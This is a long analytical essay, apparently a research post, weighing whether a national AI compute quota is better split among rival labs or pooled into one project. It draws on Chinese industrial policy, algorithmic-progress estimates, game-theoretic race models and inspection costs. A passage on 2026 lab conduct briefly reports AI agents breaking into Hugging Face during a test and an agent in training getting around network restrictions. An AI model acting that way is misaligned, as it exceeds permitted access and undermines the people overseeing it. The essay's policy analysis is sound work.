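
DeepSeek's success shows that it's hard to know in advance who deserves the compute. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded the company in 2023, and its open models soon rivalled those of much larger companies. A planner choosing a national champion in autumn 2023 would probably have picked Baidu or another established firm. Under a quota this kind of mistake would do more harm, because a newcomer that officials overlooked couldn't buy the compute it needed. But one success among hundreds of models doesn't show that dividing compute works better than concentrating it.

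Supporters of open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and adapt, partly answer the charge of duplication. In China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering says people should ask less about the race with America and more about which country's AI contributes most to the world. He expects China to do well on that measure because of open source. In *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from the spread of DeepSeek's models and proposed ways to build up open-source AI in China.

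Open release would also save compute under a cap. If one lab published a good base model, the others could adapt it without repeating the original training run, so the country would get some of the benefit of pooling without a merger. But the lab would be using its own share of the quota to help its rivals, and it might need a subsidy or a larger share to continue.

Some Chinese legal scholars want the state to improve competition without ending it. Chen and Dong (2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, an article on competition among general-purpose AI models, find that the market suffers from both low-quality rivalry among near-identical models and structural monopoly. They recommend preventive antitrust rules coordinated with industrial policy.

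### What official policy asks for

Official documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the use of AI. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims to combine AI with science, industry, public welfare and government, according to *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, a study of AI in Chinese and American industry by the Bank of China researcher Xu (2025). *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (Ma, 2026) quotes the government's 2026 work report, which promised to encourage "large-scale commercial application of AI in key sectors". Yicai Global's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use* reports that Guo Yufeng of the chip maker Phytium similarly urged the country to move on from accumulating computing power to making AI profitable.

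According to the Cairo Review, Beijing reaffirmed in the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 that private firms are an important part of the "socialist market economy". The review also describes the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which covers government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, model evaluation and management of AI risks throughout a system's life. The plan also provides for national monitoring and dispatch of compute.

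None of the provisions described in these accounts reserves frontier training for a single organisation or calls for the leading labs to merge. The dispatch provision matters most for a quota. A government that already tracks computing capacity and directs work to it has much of what it would need to ration compute among several labs, and it could use the same systems to favour one.

### Steering before seizure

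The Cairo Review article calls this pattern "state steering". Beijing can shape private labs through Party channels, security reviews, data rules, model registration, government contracts, partnerships with state-owned companies and access to compute. With so many instruments, it has little need to take over the labs. The article describes the result as a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry, in which state-owned companies build computing platforms, ministries set standards and organise consortia, and the labs remain formally independent.

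The author gives five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- A lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, particularly on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack or social unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, over Taiwan for example, or sanctions threaten the supply of compute.
- American labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms with different incentives from the state's.
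- Labs escape control of their compute by using foreign clouds, offshore clusters or foreign capital.

Even then, the author expects licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions to come before any expropriation. Under the fourth condition, an American merger could help trigger a Chinese one.

The evidence on ownership fits this fairly well. The article cites no case of Beijing forcing leading AI labs to merge or taking one over. State money does reach AI companies. ChinaTalk describes iFlytek as partly state-owned, and in March 2025 investment funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, one of the leading private labs. But three cities competing to back a favoured company is far from a national merger. By contrast, Beijing does consolidate work it considers its own. In space policy, Burke reports in *Space Sector is Test Bed for New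 Whole-of-Nation System* that it has further integrated its crewed and robotic lunar programmes.

The evidence on staff gives less support to the idea that the state takes a light touch with the labs. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to its parent firm. Neither case involved a change of ownership, and both reports rest on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, the state was restricting the people whose freedom is supposed to be the reason for leaving the labs alone.

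Another weakness of the thesis is that "steering" covers so many instruments that almost anything short of seizure would confirm it. A private lab that needed official permission for its compute, its customers and its foreign travel would still count as steered, though it might have little more independence than a state laboratory. So there is better evidence that Beijing prefers not to own labs than that it will leave them room to make their own decisions. That room matters more for dividing a quota, because without it the labs that receive shares would not really compete.

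### Is a chip shortage like a cap?

China already faces a limit on advanced compute that it did not agree to, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips for years and is still tightening the rules. *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists five constraints on the dense clusters that large models need: supply-chain risk, hardware bottlenecks, incomplete software, energy use and network security. In *Historic breakthroughs and great challenges in intelligent computing technology* (2025), the computer scientist Li Guojie treats how to overcome the compute shortage as a question of general concern.

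The chip shortage works like a quota in some respects. A Chinese lab with plenty of money can't buy as many of the best chips as it wants, and one lab's purchase may leave less for another. The stockpiling that Robin Li described is therefore more wasteful than it would be in a country with a ready supply. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China responds to the shortage by sending most of its new chips to a collective led by one company. As far as public accounts show, China has kept several competing labs, so scarcity alone hasn't forced a merger.

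Export controls differ from a treaty quota in several ways. The limit they impose has no agreed number, and nobody inspects it. It can also change, because Chinese factories can make more chips, companies can rent computing power abroad, and smugglers can bring in banned hardware. Building more capacity than a treaty quota allowed would be a violation, but under export controls it is national policy and a good reason to keep several chip makers and labs looking for ways around the shortage.

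The shortage also limits chips, whereas a quota might limit operations. When chips are scarce, every idle hour is lost capacity, so Kou's idea of sharing machines between provinces makes sense. But if the law counts operations per year, an idle chip uses none of the allowance, and a shared network would save money without letting anyone train more. Beijing's present remedies would therefore suit a cap on hardware much better than a cap on operations.

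Chinese companies and cities have bought much of the country's scarce compute themselves, and officials influence its use through contracts, leasing and state-built platforms rather than handing it all out directly. A legal quota would force officials to decide how much compute each lab may use, including labs that already own more chips than their share would allow them to run.

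## How much more could one project do with the same compute?

In the earlier example of five labs, pooling the quota made the largest possible run five times as large. But labs don't spend a whole year's compute on one run. Suppose a quota of Q operations a year is split equally among n labs, and each lab puts a fraction f of its share into its biggest run. That run uses fQ/n operations. If the labs merge and f stays the same, the biggest run uses fQ.

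A hypothetical quota of 10^28 FLOP a year, ten times the earlier example, would keep about 320,000 H100s busy on the same assumptions. If each developer uses a tenth of its compute for its biggest run (f = 0.1), a single project's biggest run uses 10^27 FLOP, while each of four equal labs can use 2.5 × 10^26. A different f would change both figures, but the single project's run would still be four times as large.

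Real labs don't have equal compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Measured in H100 equivalents, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 to 2.5 million. On the middle estimates, a merger of all five would have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute and ten times SpaceXAI's. But the five best-resourced developers in the world probably had less than half of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. So Q is best read as the part of a national quota that the government sets aside for frontier labs.

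### What is four times the compute worth?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, compared a merged project with labs whose compute was growing quickly, and estimated that consolidation alone would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Under a fixed quota nobody's compute grows, so a lab with a smaller run can catch up only through better algorithms and data.

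If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a lab with a quarter of the compute needs ln 4 / ln g years to match the merged project's run. That comes to about 15 months if g is 3 and about 9 months if g is 6.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and MIRI's Peter Barnett uses it in his work on compute caps. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, the paper used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. The paper attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. Estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to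 a fiftyfold improvement each year, so six is only a central estimate.

Other estimates widen the range in both directions. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed, which would make the gap almost three years. The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, would cut the gap to four months. But that figure measures how little compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and some of the speed probably comes from copying. If no lab in the country has done the bigger run, the country's labs can copy only foreign leaders. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. For the four labs, that means a gap of seven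 months, with a range of four months to two years.

By Ho and colleagues' average figures, four times the compute adds about 0.23 points on their capability scale. The best models were gaining 0.55 points a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so pooling four labs' compute would give the merged project about two fifths of that jump. The gain is also about the size of the gap between the best and tenth-best models in late 2025, which was about 0.2 points. That is a real lead, though perhaps smaller than "fourfold" suggests, and small enough that a well-run small lab could still beat a badly run big one.

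### Better algorithms need compute too

The conversion into months treats algorithmic progress as something that arrives at a steady pace whatever the labs do. Labs actually find better algorithms by running experiments, and the experiments use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with an equation from the economics of ideas:

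dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute spent on experiments. The positive number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. As long as E grows by a steady percentage each year, A does too. Under a fixed quota, E stops growing, and A improves by a smaller percentage each year than the year before. The estimates of three and six times a year come from a period when compute was growing fast. In a capped country, the smaller labs might therefore need more than 9 or 15 months to catch up, and that time might increase the longer the cap has been in place.

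Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not researchers, limits progress, and they call this assumption contestable. If AI systems could do much more of the research, algorithms might keep improving quickly with little extra compute. But most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run.

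The equation also implies that a merged project, with four times the compute for experiments, would eventually have algorithms 4^(λ/β) times as efficient as those of a lab working alone and in secret. If λ and β were equal, that would be another factor of four, and the merged project's biggest run would be worth sixteen of a single lab's. This second advantage shrinks as the labs learn more from one another.

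Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

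The requirements are rising about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett projects that the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Each of the four labs would have enough compute for a thousand of these a year if it used 40 percent of its share for experiments. So dividing the quota wouldn't stop small labs from inventing things. But Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that an idea still works in a very large model.

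That checking might matter a lot, according to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. If the same is true of future innovations, each year of progress would help the four labs less than the merged project. But their experiments were tiny, and they extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude, to 10^23 FLOP. The merged run in the example is ten thousand times larger than that.

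### What a merger does to the cap

A government that adopted a quota to slow dangerous capabilities would have reason not to want the fourfold gain. If the law limits only the national total, a merger advances the country's best model by the equivalent of 9 to 15 months of algorithmic progress without breaking the law. To keep the biggest run at 2.5 × 10^26, the government would have to cut the merged project's quota by three quarters or forbid larger runs.

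As before, a per-run limit shrinks the gain. If the limit is 3 × 10^26, the merged project's largest run can use only 1.2 times as much compute as each of the four labs' largest runs, and at the threefold rate of progress its lead is two months instead of 15. But it could use the remaining compute for more experiments, so it might still develop better algorithms.

### How much work do rival labs repeat?

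Labs use far more compute on experiments than on the training runs that produce their named models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that less than 10 percent of it went to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a big run, and some quotas would count operations.

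Serving customers takes up much of the rest. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and running its models for users. Using Anthropic's projections from late 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers.

Rounding these figures, suppose that each of the four labs spends 50 percent of its share on customers, 40 percent on experiments and 10 percent on its biggest run. This is generous to the biggest run, since OpenAI's numbers suggest something like 5 percent for all its final runs together. If the merged project can skip some of the experiments, because four teams no longer test the same idea, it can put the compute it saves into a bigger run:

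| Share of experiments it can skip | Biggest run (FLOP) | Compared with one lab's biggest run | Lead at 3× a year | Lead at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^27 | 4 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 percent | 1.4 × 10^27 | 5.6 times | 19 months | 12 months |
| 25 percent | 2.0 × 10^27 | 8 times | 23 months | 14 months |
| 75 percent | 4.0 × 10^27 | 16 times | 30 months | 19 months |

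The last row is the extreme case in which all four labs run exactly the same experiments. Experiments use so much compute that skipping even a quarter of them would free enough to double the biggest run.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of this work labs repeat. There is reason to think the share is well below 75 percent, because labs already take a great deal from one another. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, even though developers tend to cite their own work more than other people's. Denain and Wu describe several ways ideas spread, including papers, rumours, and training on the output of a rival's model. If copying saved a lot of experiments, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle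 the question.

Most of the waste probably comes from labs repeating each other's failed experiments, because researchers publish what worked and rarely report the ideas they dropped. My figure of 10 to 25 percent is only a guess, and the published figures don't rule out a much lower one.

The merged project could also free compute by serving fewer customers. Serving customers uses half the quota, and cutting that half by a fifth would free 10^27 FLOP, as much as skipping a quarter of the experiments. This saving may be easier to make, because Forethought expects a single project to face less pressure to sell to the public.

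### Why parallel attempts can be worth the compute

Two labs that test the same idea waste compute, but two labs that test different ideas improve the odds that one of them works. If each of n labs has an independent chance p of making some breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If four labs each have an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. A merged project that puts all the compute into one attempt needs more than a 76 percent chance of success to do better. If each lab's chance is 10 percent, the merged project needs more than 34 percent.

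Whether one project or several labs would be more likely to achieve a breakthrough depends on what makes it hard. If it requires a run of 10^27 FLOP, the chance that any of four small labs succeeds is close to zero. If the hard part is knowing what to try, extra compute adds little to one attempt, so several separate attempts are more likely to succeed.

The formula also overstates the benefit of dividing the quota, because rival labs are not independent, and when they all share a wrong assumption, they all fail. They read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and mostly build on the transformer. Some also train on the outputs of each other's models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

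We can allow for this by assuming that with probability c all four labs follow the same approach, which amounts to one attempt, and that otherwise they work independently. If each lab has a 30 percent chance of success (p = 0.3) and c = 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 76 to 53 percent. With c = 0.8 it falls to 39 percent, only 9 points above the chance for a single lab. Four labs that mostly imitate one another therefore give a country little more than one attempt, made with a quarter of the compute.

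Having less compute may lead labs to try different approaches, though. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, labs with little compute tend to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, such as DeepSeek's new methods for attention and reinforcement learning. Labs with a lot of compute may stick to proven recipes because a failed run wastes much more of it. By that reasoning, a merged project with one enormous run would be the most cautious. It could fund competing teams internally, as the Manhattan Project did with several ways of enriching uranium, but the same managers would choose the teams and decide when to stop them.

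### What merging costs

Forethought warns that a single project would be more bureaucratic and less inventive. It doesn't estimate how large the effect would be, but the warning is reasonable. A lab's progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to stop and how to keep the code in order. Among several competing labs, one will probably make these decisions better than the others, and a merged project might not be run by that lab's managers.

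The closest real example is Google's merger of its Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023. The combined lab released its first Gemini model that December, and Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it was using more compute than any American developer except OpenAI. So merging two large AI research groups needn't ruin either one. But nobody can observe how fast the two would have progressed separately, and Google had already owned both for years, so they could use the same chips before the merger.

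A merger of rival companies would be harder. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and a merger would put them back under common management with the people they had left. Researchers who disliked the result could go abroad or leave the field, taking knowledge that a compute quota can't replace. Combining the labs' computers would also be difficult. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, from companies that include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The chips are of several kinds, and engineers have to rework software tuned for one kind before it runs well on another. Until they did, the merged project couldn't use all four labs' compute for one run.

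Berg and Ho add that very large runs need preparatory runs to find problems, and that these take time no matter how many chips a lab has. They suggest this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than OpenAI expected.

If all this delayed the merged project by a year, it would lose its 9-month lead and fall behind the separate labs at the sixfold rate of progress, but would still be 3 months ahead at the threefold rate. A lasting loss of pace would do more damage than a single delay. Suppose the separate labs improve their algorithms threefold each year and the merged project, slowed by its own size, only twofold. The labs' better algorithms would offset the project's fourfold advantage in compute in about three and a half years, and after that the country would have a better model if it had kept the labs separate.

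## Would one project race less than several labs?

People who favour a single project often argue that competing labs cut safety work to stay ahead. A lab that spends a month testing a model bears the full burden of the delay but gets only part of the benefit, because a disaster would also hurt its rivals and everyone else. A fixed quota sharpens this trade-off, because any compute a lab uses for safety has to come out of training, experiments or serving customers, whereas today it can buy more chips.

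### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, while losing teams can't cause one.

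Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and µ. As µ grows, the main factor deciding the race shifts from risk-taking to capability.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut costs it ε/n on average. The race settles where the gain equals the cost:

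s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows: its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 0.5:

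| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

In one case extra teams make the race safer. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams a weak one rarely wins. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams couldn't find out one another's capabilities. A quota would make capabilities harder to hide, because officials would probably publish the labs' shares, and each lab could learn a lot about its rivals from them. Equal shares would also bring the labs closer together in capability, which makes the race more dangerous.

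A lone team in this model gains nothing by cutting corners, so it takes full precautions. But if five American labs merged and one Chinese project remained, there would still be two teams. When teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as six with an enmity of one third. A merger that replaced a commercial rivalry with a more hostile national one could therefore fail to reduce the risk.

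### Who should get the cheap compute?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the compute itself. Each developer buys compute at a given price and splits it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Here "safety" means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one. B and A measure how productive each kind of work is, α and β measure how well it scales, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize, and every developer loses something if there is a disaster.

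The model has only one round. The developers know everything about each other, and none can enter or leave. Jensen and colleagues found its equilibria by computer and tested their claims at many settings, but did not prove the claims mathematically.

They find that if the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, developers cut their safety work too much when compute gets expensive. A tight quota also makes compute scarce, so by the same logic it might not make labs safer on its own.

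The result that most favours a single project is that subsidising one developer's compute heavily enough can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. In a footnote, Jensen and colleagues warn that this may fail if developers value advanced AI for its own sake, or value getting it sooner, even without competition. A state project meant to reach superintelligence quickly would be that kind of developer.

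Modest subsidies are much less reliable. Suppose the government halves the price of compute for a lab that is only a little more careful than its rival. The rival may neglect safety to keep up, and the careful lab's extra safety work may not make up for it. Subsidising the less careful lab is sometimes better, because that lab is then under less pressure to race, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Subsidising the careful lab reliably helps only if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival thinks it is, and if only the winner can cause a disaster.

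A government that raised the safest lab's share of a quota from 25 to 30 percent might make things worse. But because the total is fixed, any compute one lab gains is compute the others lose, so a decisive advantage might be easier to create with a quota than with prices.

Merging labs also raises performance, which makes safety harder. Take α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, and suppose four labs each put nine units of compute into performance and one into safety, which gives each lab nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster. A merged project that keeps the same proportions has twice the performance of each separate lab, but its odds fall to 4.5 to one, or about 82 percent. If every lab can cause a disaster independently, the four separate labs all avoid one 66 percent of the time, so the merger helps. If only the winner can cause one, the separate labs are safe 90 percent of the time, so the merger hurts.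 A merged project that kept performance at nine units and spent the other 31 on safety would be safe 98 percent of the time. It could do this because it has no rival, but only if its managers wanted to.

### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has the closest model to a divided quota, because it holds the industry's total resources fixed. In the model, splitting those resources among more firms moves them from safety to speed and makes it more likely that AGI ends in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Consolidation can help in some circumstances, and so can ways for firms to commit to restraint.

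Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect. Labs race from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field, and each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable:

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
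|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all labs, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all labs, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. The 75 percent figure for three labs is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, and when Gan lowers it to 25 percent, the best common rule reduces the risk to about 4 percent. Gan also assumes that each lab keeps its own compute when another joins and that this compute doubles every six months, which a quota would prevent.

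In Gan's equations, a single lab has the same incentives as several labs under the best common rule. So a government could get the same result without a merger if it could limit how fast every lab moves. That rule nearly stops capability research, and a national project worried about China would be unlikely to choose it. If the country will accept only a year's delay, the risk falls from 75 to 47 percent.

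A lab that slows down alone still reduces the risk somewhat. If it adopts the best common rule while its two rivals choose freely, the rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is a little over a quarter of the reduction when all three labs follow the rule.

Labs may slow down even without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. In one pattern they describe, the firm behind always races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. According to Gan's summary, racing can go on forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold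 back. Mutual audits might therefore provide some of the restraint that a merger would.

### How competitors behave

People do race in laboratory games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one version in which two players run AI companies for at least five rounds. A "Safe" move costs money and advances a company by 1, while an "Unsafe" move advances it by 1.5 and raises the risk that it loses everything at the end. The company in front wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponent's previous move and chose "Unsafe" more often when they were behind. This finding was exploratory, and the game left out the shared danger that is central to the argument about labs, because a player's bad luck ruined only that player.

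The conduct of real labs in 2026 gives evidence for both sides. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote its policy, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict for a race in which all competitors know each other's progress.

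Yet between July and September, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work while still competing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around network restrictions, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

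Labs can stop despite competition, but these pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the August ones were short. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The pauses are better evidence of how rivals react to a visible failure than of how much they spend to prevent one. A single project might have waited longer, or it might have resumed sooner with no competitors watching.

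### Do labs also compete to be safer?

Competition can also produce what Forethought calls a "race to the top". Rival labs have reason to publish safety research and expose each other's faults. They also have reason to build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ, where better performance doesn't make safety harder. Their example is the self-driving car, which nobody would buy if it drove well but crashed often.

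*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also models a commercial motive for safety. The company that provides an AI model and the firms that build products on it each choose how much to invest in safety to raise their profits, and safety-related costs can depend on how much customers use the system. But this motive covers only harms that cost the company money. It may work well against a chatbot that gives dangerous advice and do little to prevent a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to sue.

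Rivals appear to have matched each other's promises once, in September 2026. Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This is weak evidence of a race to the top, since promises are easy to make and evaluators needn't slow a lab down.

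In Gan's model, more safety work only partly reduces the risk while labs still race. Requiring every lab to use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, because labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to about 4 percent.

### How a rival country might react

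Pooling a quota would give a country a longer lead, but how much time that leaves for a pause depends on how quickly others catch up. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads disappear within months, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But benchmark scores are a poor measure of time, because a small gap near the top of a test can take a long time to close.

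*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates the time more directly, again with assumed numbers. A country six months behind initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can use those months for safety work. But if it only slows down late in the race, the follower may catch up when the systems are already very capable. In Gan's calculations, some rules that make the leading country safer at home then raise the risk for the world.

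Forethought notes that the American lead might even shrink if China responded to an American merger by merging its own projects and handled the merger better. It also thinks a single project's stronger security would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal.

How likely China is to respond this way is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. If they are right, an American merger could start the race it was meant to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would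 be better off if neither raced. They reply that racing may make sense if the other side is certain to race, but neither side can be sure of that, and each can influence the other's choice.

Under a verified cap on both countries, the rival couldn't respond to a merger by building more data centres, but it could pool its own quota. If both countries pooled under a treaty that limits only national totals, neither would gain on the other, and both would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A limit on compute per training run would remove most of the reason to pool, and it would matter more than the number of labs.

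Both governments would also have to trust the cap. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. Armstrong and colleagues' table gives some reason for caution. Teams that know one another's strength take more risks in most races where skill matters more than risk-taking, but those teams have no agreement limiting what they may do.

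Gan calculates how long a pause between two countries could hold. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. It could catch up in 12 months at the start, but in under six after two years. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to deter cheating after about 19 months. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would never work if monitoring cost twice as much.

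A national compute cap would remove the main cause of that decline, because declared chips would stop growing in number or power. Better algorithms and hidden chips could still shorten the warning time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal quotas would probably be easier for China to accept than a permanent disadvantage, but they would give the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

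## Is one project easier to oversee and secure?

Enforcing a compute quota takes people who can count operations, read safety tests and notice when a lab trains something it shouldn't, and few people outside the labs can do this. This shortage is the first practical argument for a single project. Inspectors would deal with one set of records and one chain of command, and an order to stop a training run would go to one manager instead of five. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that a government project could apply one set of rules for pausing without fearing that a less careful competitor would pull ahead.

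Inspectors might also have fewer sites to visit, but this is the least certain of the savings. Merging labs that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, wouldn't move the chips.

### How many inspectors would a merger save?

Suppose a country has 40 qualified inspectors, and each project takes five of them full-time just to learn its software, follow its staff changes and keep track of what it is training. The rest do the checking.

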